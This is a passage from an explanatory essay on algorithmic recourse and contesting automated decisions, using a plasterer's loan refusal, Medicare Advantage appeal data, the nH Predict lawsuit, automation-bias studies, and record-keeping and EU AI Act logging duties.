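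Neither formula includes the side effects of an action. If the plasterer sells a plastering machine to repay the 3 and then earns 2 less, the score is 28 − 10 = 18, and the bank refuses again. Causal recourse methods are designed to prevent this by modelling how a change in one feature affects the others. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build.

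Short advice can also omit something the applicant needs to know. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching the conditions under which the advice holds. One sample card warns a loan applicant not to open a checking account and to keep more than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) suggests that banks explain what may happen if applicants reapply after following only part of the advice, and let them disclose earlier applications so that new advice is less likely to conflict with the old.

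### Why the advice expires

The plasterer can save 500 a month, so repaying 3,000 takes six months. The plasterer then returns with the score of 20 that the bank had asked for, but the bank now requires 24 and refuses again.

An applicant who follows the advice may still be refused because the bank has retrained its model. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) takes its title from such cases. In experiments in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), updating models on changed data could invalidate advice from leading methods, including causal ones. Advice that asks for the smallest change is especially fragile, because it brings the applicant only just up to the cut-off.

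Economic change can make advice fail even if the bank keeps the same model and cut-off. If building work becomes scarce and the plasterer's income falls to 26, repaying 3 gives a score of only 16. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) proved that if the model doesn't change and the circumstances of a group of similar people follow no trend, the best advice for that group stays the best. They also proved that for any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail.

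New advice at the second refusal may not solve the problem, because following it takes time too. The plasterer could clear the whole debt in sixteen months and reach a score of 30, but if the cut-off kept rising by 4 every six months, the bank would by then require nearly 31.

De Toni and colleagues' own method forecasts a range of circumstances the applicant may be in at a chosen future date, then looks for an action that works across that range. They tested it on three datasets to which they had added artificial trends. On the loan data, 72% of its advice still worked at the last time step, compared with 39% for the best alternative, although the results varied greatly between runs. On data about reoffending, the final figure was 78%, compared with 87% for an older method, because De Toni's method had underestimated the trend. A fuller test would need records of people who reapply, which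 banks have but rarely share.

Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. If the bank can make only ten loans a month and thirty refused applicants all reach 20, at least twenty will be refused again. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this competition in *Setting the Right Expectations*. Each simulation started with 100 applicants and ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the ten highest scorers got loans and eight to twelve newcomers joined. They ran each version 20 times. They measured recourse reliability, which is the share of people who got the loan among those who had reached their target score.

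In one version of the model, refused applicants either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. The advice's reliability was close to zero when about half or more followed it and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. In other versions the cut-off fell, so the advice worked but people had done more than they needed to. The applicants were randomly generated, so the figures do not show how often real advice fails. The model also fits university admissions better than most lending, where the number of loans is rarely fixed. For cases with limited places, *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025) describes a program that learns to give advice meant to remain valid for a set period.

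### Better scores and better borrowers

The bank's own advice may have led it to raise its cut-off. Suppose people who score 20 repay 80% of the time and people who score 14 repay 65% of the time. Some refused applicants pay off 3 from their earnings. Others borrow 3 from a cousin to clear the debt on file, so they still owe as much as before. If this second group still repays 65% of the time and makes up half of the people who now score 20, the repayment rate at that score drops to 72.5%. The bank then raises its cut-off to 24, and the plasterer, who did pay off the debt, loses the loan as well.

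This is a form of performative prediction. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice performatively valid if the people it would have helped under the old model are still accepted after the model learns from those who followed it. Their main example is a company screening applicants for programming jobs. A master's degree teaches people to program, so it should remain a useful sign of ability. Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is normally a result of being able to program, but software can fake it. If the company advises people to be more active there, many may fake it, and the next model will learn to ignore it.

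König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that alters the model's decision. Causal recourse is the easiest action likely to alter the decision, directly or through side effects. Improvement-focused recourse is the easiest action likely to make the person truly qualified. The researchers tested all three on five kinds of artificial data and a model of first-year college grades, and deliberately made symptoms of ability easier to change than its causes.

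In the college example, retraining reduced the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed either of the first two kinds of advice. It did not change the acceptance rate for improvement-focused advice in any setting. The size of the drop partly reflects the costs the researchers chose, but a drop is expected when people can easily fake something that raises their score.

Even advice that makes people better qualified can fail to get them accepted. In another of König and colleagues' examples, 55% of the people who already have a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. The people it rejects have no degree and tend to work less independently. If they all follow the company's advice to get a degree, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, a retrained model rejects everyone with a degree,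 including those who already had one. The company could avoid this by ignoring GitHub activity when it makes decisions and gives advice, but its predictions might become less accurate.

König and colleagues sensibly recommend that lenders give only advice that would make someone a better borrower. To do this, a lender needs to know what causes people to repay, but its records may show only what tends to accompany repayment. Paying off debt from earnings probably does help, while opening a savings account may just be something reliable borrowers tend to do.

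### Who should bear the risk of change

Robust recourse asks the applicant to do more than the present model requires, in case the model changes. If the bank had advised the plasterer to repay 5, the score would have been 24 and the second application would have succeeded. But repaying 5 takes ten months instead of six, and if the cut-off had stayed at 20, the plasterer would have waited four months longer than necessary. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) explains that such methods often prepare for the worst model within a chosen range, which critics consider too cautious.

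Advice may also be harder for some groups to follow than for others. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (November 2026), Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi reported 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets with three robust methods. They trained a model on half of each dataset, gave advice to the people it refused, and tested that advice on models trained on the other half. The most robust advice tended to move people towards parts of the data where approvals were most common, which usually reflect the majority group. More robust advice generally went with a wider gap between groups in how much people had to change. With some methods, the gap kept widening after the advice had become as reliable as it could get.

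Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should do some of the work. When a bank retrains, it can usually find several models that are about equally accurate but treat some applicants differently. If a randomly chosen one would approve the plasterer with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independently chosen models would do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, this is 87.5%. The plasterer could repay 3 instead of 5, and the bank would look for an accurate model that still accepted the result.

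The formula considers one applicant at a time, but a bank has to choose one model for everybody. When Ganesh and colleagues chose the model that kept the most advice valid, choosing from 10 candidates helped and choosing from 100 helped more, but some people's advice still became invalid. The two halves of each dataset came from the same source, so the experiments did not include anything like a recession. If the plasterer has become a much worse risk, there may be no accurate model that approves the loan.

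### Promising the loan

A lender could instead promise to stand by its advice. Wachter and colleagues suggested either judging the returning applicant by the original model or agreeing by contract to give the favourable decision if the applicant meets the terms within a set period. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) reports an argument that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, even if the model changes in the meantime. Under any of these arrangements, the plasterer would get the loan at 20.

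The cost to the bank depends on why the cut-off rose. Suppose, as in the earlier lending example, that the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so that it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. If the plasterer's chance is 85% and the new model underestimates it, the bank can expect to earn 0.25 by keeping its promise. If a recession has reduced the chance to 75%, the bank can expect to lose 0.25. On a hundred such promises it would expect to lose 25, which is as much as it expects to earn on 50 loans to people with a 90% chance of repaying.

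If the chance of repayment is 60%, the bank's expected loss is 1 per loan, and the promise may no longer be good for the plasterer either. Using the earlier figures for credit scores, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average when the chance of repayment is below two-thirds. A recession could also make many promises expensive at once, when the bank can least afford them.

A promise limited to about twelve months seems reasonable for ordinary loans. The bank can cap the number of promises and require that the applicant's income not fall and that they take on no new debts. It can also spread the cost of a few bad loans across its business, while the plasterer cannot recover six months of savings. The promise should state the amount and the interest rate, because otherwise the bank could keep it by offering a loan that nobody would want. It should also apply only to changes that make someone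 a better borrower, or the bank will lose money on applicants who have merely moved their debts to relatives.

The main risk of making advice binding is that banks would stop giving it. Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR does not directly address advice on how to get a better decision, so a European bank could respond by giving only reasons. Fonseca and colleagues suggest a less demanding option, which is to attach a deadline and a percentage to the advice, such as "if you make these changes by June, you have a 70% chance of approval." The plasterer could then decide whether six months of saving was worth the risk. The bank would have to check afterwards that about 70% of the people who received that estimate and made the changes got loans.

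### Why recourse suits credit better

This kind of advice suits credit decisions because people can reapply and change some of what lenders consider. Urgent medical decisions leave little time for either. Even when a patient can wait, the model may not indicate what to do. Wachter and colleagues' example of a diabetes model gives the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would be 0.51, but not how she could reach it.

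In decisions about care, the changes that would lead to a better decision may be undesirable. The insurer's model predicted a seventeen-day stay partly from the 84-year-old patient's living arrangements. If it predicts longer stays for people who live alone, a married patient might most easily get more days if the spouse moved out. Nobody should advise this, and it would not change how much care the patient needs for a broken hip.

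Criminal records pose a different problem because a defendant cannot undo a conviction. Ustun and colleagues argue that a model based on age and criminal history should at least let defendants change a prediction of reoffending by clearing their record, since otherwise some people would be predicted to reoffend because of their age alone. Courts could also count only recent convictions, much as a lender can count only recent defaults. But this would do little for a defendant awaiting trial, who needs a bail decision now and cannot follow advice to find a job from jail. Recourse is more useful for repeated decisions, such as parole, if the prisoner can get a place on the recommended course.

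Recourse also assumes that the refusal was correct, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. If 3 of the 8 in the plasterer's file is really a stranger's debt, the bank is in effect advising the plasterer to pay off the stranger's loan. Correcting the file would raise the score to 20 at once, so the plasterer needs the decision reversed, not six months of saving.

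## Challenging a past decision

To get the refusal reversed, the plasterer has to notice the mistake, find evidence of it, send the evidence to the right organisation in time and convince whoever reads it. Some people never challenge a decision because nobody told them that software played a part in it. Even people who see their file may not know what would count as a good reason to change the decision.

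### Wrong about the person, or wrong given the facts

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the aims of the organisation that made it. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision to refuse someone who would have repaid is "normatively incorrect". But the bank cannot know who will repay, so it lends whenever the chance of repayment is above some threshold. If it refuses someone whose true circumstances put them above that threshold, the decision is "epistemically incorrect", whether or not that person would have repaid.

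In symbols, *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, *x* stands for the applicant's true features, *p*(*x*) for the chance that someone with those features repays, and *τ* for the threshold. The three rules are:

- correct about the outcome: lend if *y* = 1
- correct given the features: lend if *p*(*x*) > *τ*
- what the bank actually does: lend if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

Here *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the data on file, so the bank can make a wrong decision because of a bad model, bad data or both.

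Consider a lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment and has 100 applicants with the plasterer's features. If 70 of them would repay, refusing all 100 is correct given their features but wrong about those 70. If 90 would repay but the model estimates 60%, every refusal is wrong given the features, even for the ten applicants who would have defaulted.

This approach is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank will find it awkward to defend a decision that fails the bank's own test. But it doesn't help an applicant who objects to the test itself, for example because the threshold is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave discrimination aside, since other researchers have covered it at length.

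### What an explanation can prove

Researchers have often hoped that explanations would give people grounds to challenge a decision. If an explanation conflicts with common sense, this suggests that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three popular explanation methods and concluded that, even if the common-sense rule is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, not necessarily in the decision being challenged.

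Counterfactual explanations can conflict with the rule that nearly identical people should get the same decision. For example, the bank that subtracts twice an applicant's debts from their income and requires a score of 20, in thousands, would refuse someone with an income of 30,000 and debts of 5,050. The applicant scores 19.9 and learns that owing 50 less would have been enough. It seems absurd for a loan to depend on so small a difference, and if both versions of the applicant deserve the same answer, one of the two decisions must be wrong. That could be the approval, in which case the bank should have refused both. Even a perfect model with a strict cut-off will separate some nearly identical people.

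LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of a loan applicant's data, records the model's estimated chance of repayment for each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results. If the formula gives income a negative weight, earning more appears to count against the applicant. If the formula fits closely enough and higher income actually makes repayment more likely, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong. The refusal may still be right, because an inaccurate estimate can fall on the correct side of the lender's threshold. For example, if the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, it should refuse an applicant whose true chance is 60%, even though the model wrongly estimated 55%.

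Anchors, the third method, looks for conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision. It might find that the bank's model refuses 95% of similar applicants who are self-employed and have recently moved house. An applicant might believe that a clean repayment record is a sufficient reason to lend. If more than 5% of these self-employed recent movers have clean records, the model must be refusing some people who meet that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues infer that the model makes an error among similar cases, but not necessarily in this applicant's case. If the applicant's rule had no exceptions, the applicant could point to the clean record and would not need Anchors. In practice, such rules usually have exceptions. For example, a good salary may not be a sufficient reason to lend to someone with heavy debts.

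Most models make errors somewhere, so none of these conflicts gives the bank much reason to reverse one particular refusal.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better grounds, the simplest being an incorrect entry in the file. If part of the plasterer's recorded debt belongs to a stranger and the same model approves the corrected file, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, the plasterer needs to see the data the bank used and needs what-if access, which is Freiesleben and colleagues' term for being able to try the model on corrected data. Without it, the plasterer could prove that the entry was wrong but not that it affected the decision.

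A person may also have grounds for a challenge if equally good models disagree about their case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Such models may differ only because of arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the fitting process. Say the bank fits 100 of them, and 60 refuse the plasterer while 40 approve. If lending is correct given the features, 60 models are wrong, and if refusing is correct, 40 are wrong. At least 40% are therefore wrong about the plasterer. In general, and assuming that the data on file is accurate,

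P(a randomly chosen model is wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

This shows that the decision was fragile, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong. The 40% applies to a model picked at random, before anyone knows its answer, and most of the models still refuse the loan. A sensible bank would ask an employee to review the case more closely instead of reversing the decision automatically. Agreement between models does not prove that a refusal is right either. If the bank has never lent to self-employed tradespeople, all 100 models will have learned from records with the same gap and may make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the bank should choose the models at random and without regard to the applicant, since it could otherwise pick ones that agree with its decision.

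The remaining ground is relevant facts that the model never considered, which they call overruling evidence. The plasterer might have a signed contract for two years' work on a housing estate. The refusal could be correct given the features in the model but incorrect once the contract is included. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. A loan officer will not always do that, and applicants choose what to send, so someone who has just lost a contract is unlikely to mention it. The bank also has no formula for the value of a contract, so the plasterer has to explain why it makes repayment more likely.

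These proposals would cost organisations money, and what-if access might reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions may already entitle people in the EU to this kind of evidence, but this is their own interpretation of the law.

### Who asks the questions

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestability. They require only information that is good enough to trigger a review, even if it is not good enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, a counterfactual explanation can be useful even when it does not prove an error.

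Counterfactuals can be especially useful in cases of discrimination. If a model rejected a job applicant but would have offered them an interview if they were white and otherwise identical, the applicant has a strong complaint without having to show that any of the model's predictions were wrong. But finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. A model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general, so somebody has to test combinations of characteristics. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations of changes, and five give 31.

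A counterfactual may also provide only part of the evidence needed to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that used personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have led to an interview, but not that his disorder had caused the poor result or was irrelevant to the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to help show that the disorder was irrelevant, but another applicant might not.

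In one invented example, a hospital's model gives a vegan patient a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the risk would be lower if the patient ate meat. The model has learned that vegan diets often provide too little iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply. The explanation helps only a patient who knows enough medicine to see this.

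An organisation that selects the counterfactuals could select harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who understands the law, the subject and the software. The organisation would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar, although the two papers disagree about how much a counterfactual can prove. Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions, so they do not address how someone could challenge a judge's use of a score.

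*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes contestability more broadly, as a continuing relationship in which people affected by a system can ask the humans who control it to intervene. They can contest unjust or illegitimate decisions as well as mistaken ones, so a patient could object to an insurer using a length-of-stay model at all. Huang and Grote treat that objection as a question about whether the insurer should use the model, which requires different information from a dispute about one patient. Their distinction helps in deciding what to put in a letter, but the broader account fits the nursing-home case better, because a family with excellent evidence can still lose if it misses the deadline or cannot pay for care while it waits.

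### Filing in time

The patient in the nursing facility may have about a day to appeal, because the standard form can arrive two days before coverage ends and a fast appeal is due by noon on the day before coverage ends. If the form arrives on Tuesday afternoon and coverage ends on Thursday, the family has until noon on Wednesday. An independent organisation under contract to Medicare then reviews the case. If it agrees with the insurer, the patient may have to pay for any days in the facility after coverage ended. A family can appeal late, but the review will usually take longer, and bills will continue to arrive during it.

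A defendant in jail may give up for a different reason. The Philadelphia and Miami study found that detention makes people more likely to plead guilty, and once a guilty plea ends the case, the court has little practical reason to reconsider the score from the bail hearing.

### What appeals reveal about denials

In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve care before it will pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Only 11.5% of those denials led to an appeal, up from 7.5% in 2019, but insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

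Of every 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal, and insurers reversed about 93. The mistakes were therefore about four-fifths of appealed denials, not necessarily of all denials. Nobody knows how appeals of the other 885 would have ended. If every denial had been appealed, insurers could have reversed anywhere from 9.3% of them, if all the additional appeals failed, to 97.8%, if all succeeded.

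People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some may be too ill to appeal, or have nobody to help them. A random sample of denials avoids this problem. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. An error rate of 13% is compatible with a reversal rate of 81%. For example, both would occur if 130 of 1,000 denials were wrong, 93 of those 130 patients appealed and won, and 22 other patients appealed and lost.

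The reversal of a denial on appeal may not mean that the insurer misjudged the original request. KFF points out that the request may have lacked documents that arrived with the appeal. Those documents could show that the patient needed the care without showing that the insurer had misread its original file.

The results of appeals vary between insurers. Patients and their doctors appealed against 1.6% of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and succeeded in 51.0% of those appeals, while appeals to Centene succeeded 95.5% of the time. These figures cover every kind of care that needs prior authorisation, so they do not show how often insurers wrongly refuse nursing care. The government is testing collecting more detailed data in 2026 and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027.

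### The nH Predict lawsuit

The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict have treated a reversal rate as an error rate. Their original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the program had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. According to the article *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, they inferred the program's inaccuracy from how often appeals succeeded. But if only two in every 1,000 denials led to an appeal, a 90% success rate on appeal would be very poor evidence of whether the other 998 denials were wrong.

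No court has found that nH Predict has a 90% error rate or that the insurer used it to deny care. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the patients' claims in 2025 because federal law overrode them, but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), both depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims.

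The order expressly defers the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It requires the insurer to hand over documents on how the program works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and any savings the insurer expected from buying naviHealth. But the patients will not get the program's source code, data or rules, because the magistrate judge did not think them relevant to a claim that the insurer broke a promise about who makes decisions. The patients may therefore be able to prove that the insurer relied on the program but not be able to test the program's accuracy.

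The order also cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding is a good reason to look at earlier documents, but it does not show how much of the increase was due to the program, because naviHealth's staff began managing this care for the insurer at the same time.

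If the patients win the lawsuit, they could recover what they overpaid for their insurance or receive compensation for the broken terms of their plans (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Neither measure of damages would necessarily pay for the care they missed. The insurer has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from reconsidering prices that went through a regulator.

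In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September, Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the insurer to add its new defence and gave the patients more time for expert evidence. It also asked both sides to propose other extensions, so the May dates may have changed. By 18 September, the docket kept by Georgetown Law listed no ruling on a class action.

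### How well people review software's decisions

People generally want a person to review an automated decision. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked participants to choose between review processes. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. For *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller read submissions about Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The people and organisations who wrote them disagreed about what contestability involves, but tended to imagine something like an appeal against a human decision.

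Human involvement in the original decision may not satisfy people the way an appeal does. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) presented 267 people with an imaginary loan application. The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. A bank therefore cannot assume that applicants will accept a loan officer's involvement in place of an appeal.

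All three studies concern what people want or consider fair, but a reviewer can seem fair while approving the software's mistakes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour. Even when shown the software's risk score, participants predicted less accurately than the software alone, and they were poor at judging whether the score was accurate.

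Even experienced reviewers can be misled by a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with assessments that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of scans correctly when those assessments were right and about 20% when they were wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 46%. A senior reviewer would therefore catch more errors than a junior one, but would still miss many.

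In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found better results outside the laboratory. They studied staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in a US county, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice that something was wrong.

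Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate risk scores.

These studies examine people who see the software's output while making the original decision. A reviewer on appeal may do better, because the appeal gives them new evidence and a reason to look for an error. *How AI Can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes that experts review automated decisions only when someone appeals. This would save time and let the experts concentrate on disputed cases. But it relies on people appealing the decisions that are incorrect, and in Medicare Advantage almost nine in ten denials go unchallenged.

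Software can influence a case even if the human reviewer never sees its prediction. UnitedHealth Group says its physicians do not rely on nH Predict when deciding whether to deny care. But it also says care coordinators use the program to help choose when to review a patient's need for care, although the coordinators have the final say over the date. A prediction of seventeen days could therefore lead to a review near the seventeenth day, and that review could lead to a denial even if the physician judged the medical records independently.

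Lawyers who bring or defend such cases increasingly rely on learned systems too. In predictive coding, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the labels to classify the rest. Kluttz and Mulligan (2019) interviewed lawyers and suppliers for *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession*. They found that limited understanding of the software could lead lawyers to trust it too much or too little, and that lawyers often depended on technical experts to assess it. They recommend software that shows lawyers the choices built into it and lets them change those choices while they work. A lawyer could then question how the software defines relevance before it excludes a document that a patient needs. The same idea could help an insurer's reviewers find mistakes before patients do.

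### After a successful appeal

A reversal usually settles only one decision by one organisation. If a bank approves a plasterer's loan after seeing that a debt on the credit file belongs to someone else, the plasterer still has to get the credit bureau to correct the file, or a van-leasing firm may refuse for the same reason. A patient who wins a fast appeal gets further coverage, but the insurer can later send another notice with a new end date for coverage. The family then has to appeal again, perhaps with less energy and money.

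Some harm cannot be reversed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge: lawsuit over UnitedHealth use of AI can continue* describes the allegations of Carol Clemens, one of the patients in the nH Predict case. Clemens went home in January 2024, unable to pay for the nursing facility, fell three days later, and within another three days was in an emergency room with a severe brain bleed. If the allegations are true, an insurer that admitted its mistake a week after ending coverage could have refunded the bills, but it would have been too late to prevent the fall.

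A successful challenge can also improve the data that later models learn from. If an appeal gives the 84-year-old patient ten more days of care, the record will show a stay of 27 days, and the supplier can see that its prediction of 17 was too low. If the bank lends to the plasterer after all, it will find out whether the plasterer repays. But the bank and the insurer get this information only about people who appeal and win.

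## Records of decisions and responsibility for them

Suppose a bank refuses a plasterer a loan, and three years later the plasterer finds out that the credit file included a stranger's missed payments. By then the credit bureau has corrected the file, and the bank has replaced its model and changed its cut-off for approval. The bank's current software might approve the same application, but somebody would need the old records to find out whether the refusal was wrong at the time.

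### What a reviewer needs

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, proposed building systems so that outsiders can review the whole process behind a decision. They call this reviewability, a concept they took from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges applying this law generally ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the result was right. For example, an official must consider everything relevant, ignore everything irrelevant and not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. A court can often check this from the paperwork, although officials have no general duty to give reasons.

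The same approach would let a reviewer find many of a bank's mistakes without understanding how its model works. For example, the stored application might list someone else's debt, or a description of the training data might show that the data included hardly any self-employed people.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The records of commissioning might include the supplier's contract and the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved the system. These records matter because a fault often starts outside the model, for instance when a bank uses a score for a purpose it was not designed for. Such information is often missing because nobody thought to write it down, not because someone hid it.

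Keeping everything is not the answer. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them, since an organisation can bury the important facts under thousands of pages. But incomplete records can make a problem seem to lie in the wrong place. The framework leaves each organisation to work out what to keep. For one refused loan, a reviewer would need at least these six records:

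| Record | Example | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The file as it stood that day, with two missed payments | The bureau has since corrected the file, so nobody can show what the model received |
| Model version | The bureau's fourth model, with its data-cleaning steps | A newer model gives a different score, which proves nothing about the old one |
| Threshold | The bank's cut-off of 600 | Nobody can tell whether a corrected score would have been enough |
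| Output | A score of 580 | Nobody can check that the reconstruction gives the original result |
| Human action | A loan officer confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds | Nobody can tell whether a person considered the case |
| Notice | A letter dated 4 March giving "delinquency on accounts" as the reason | Nobody can compare the stated reason with the real one, or say when a deadline began |

For example, if the cut-off was 600 and the old model gives the corrected file a score of 610, the bank refused the plasterer's loan because of the mistake. If the cut-off had been 620, the bank would have refused the loan anyway. All six records also need the same reference number and reliable dates, or a reviewer may apply March's cut-off to a decision made in January.

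When a credit bureau holds the scoring model and a bank sets the cut-off, neither can reconstruct a refusal on its own. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend that deployers have contracts that let them audit the supplier or compel the supplier to provide information. They cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy, because another company owned the system and had intellectual property rights in it.

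### Proving that nobody changed the rule

A bank could also alter its records. If it had really used a cut-off of 560 and refused the plasterer by mistake, it could later write 600 in the file. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, suggested preventing this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left with a third party. Before using a rule, the bank calculates

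*c* = H(*k*, *R*).

Here *R* is a file containing the model and the cut-off, *k* is a long random key, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The bank publishes the resulting string, *c*, and keeps *R* and *k* secret. Years later, it gives *R* and *k* to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the bank has changed even one digit of the cut-off, the result will not match *c*. In practice, the bank cannot find a different file and key that give the same string.

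The random key keeps the rule secret in the meantime. Without the key, someone who knew everything except the cut-off could find it by trying each of the 551 whole numbers from 300 to 850.

The bank can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could prove that the committed rule produces a refusal when applied to the plasterer's data, while keeping the weights secret. This is practical for a simple scoring formula but takes much more computing for a large model.

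A commitment proves only which rule the bank fixed in advance. Unless the bank also commits to the applicant's data, it can run the original rule on an altered file. The rule itself may also be bad. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US visa lottery, in which the State Department had to cancel the results announced in 2011 because a programming error had favoured people who applied early. A commitment would have shown only that the department ran the faulty program as written.

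Publishing the program would not always reveal such faults. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) quotes Kroll and colleagues' view that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Other techniques can sometimes test the process without the code, and the code may be too hard to analyse. Commitments are most useful when the applicant suspects that the bank treated one person differently from everyone else or invented its reasons afterwards.

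### Duties to log, monitor and report

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The act specifies the contents of these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. For credit scoring, it requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, so a log might comply without all six records in the table. Suppliers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, although banks keep theirs as part of the records that financial services law requires. Suppliers must also keep technical documentation, including descriptions of the training data and test results, for ten years after the system goes on the market.

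The supplier must collect and analyse information about how the system performs in use. It normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan would count if the system had discriminated illegally, but probably not if it had only underestimated one applicant's ability to repay. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities.

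The logging and documentation rules are among those postponed until December 2027 or August 2028. The articles on suppliers' monitoring and incident reports kept their original date of August 2026, but they depend on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, as does the right to an explanation. Even once all the rules apply, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

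American lenders must already keep the loan application, the information used to assess it, and the notice and reasons sent to the applicant. Regulation B requires them to keep these records for 25 months for consumer loans, but generally only 12 months for loans to small businesses, such as a plasterer's loan for a van. A lender that learns of an investigation or lawsuit must keep the records until the case ends.

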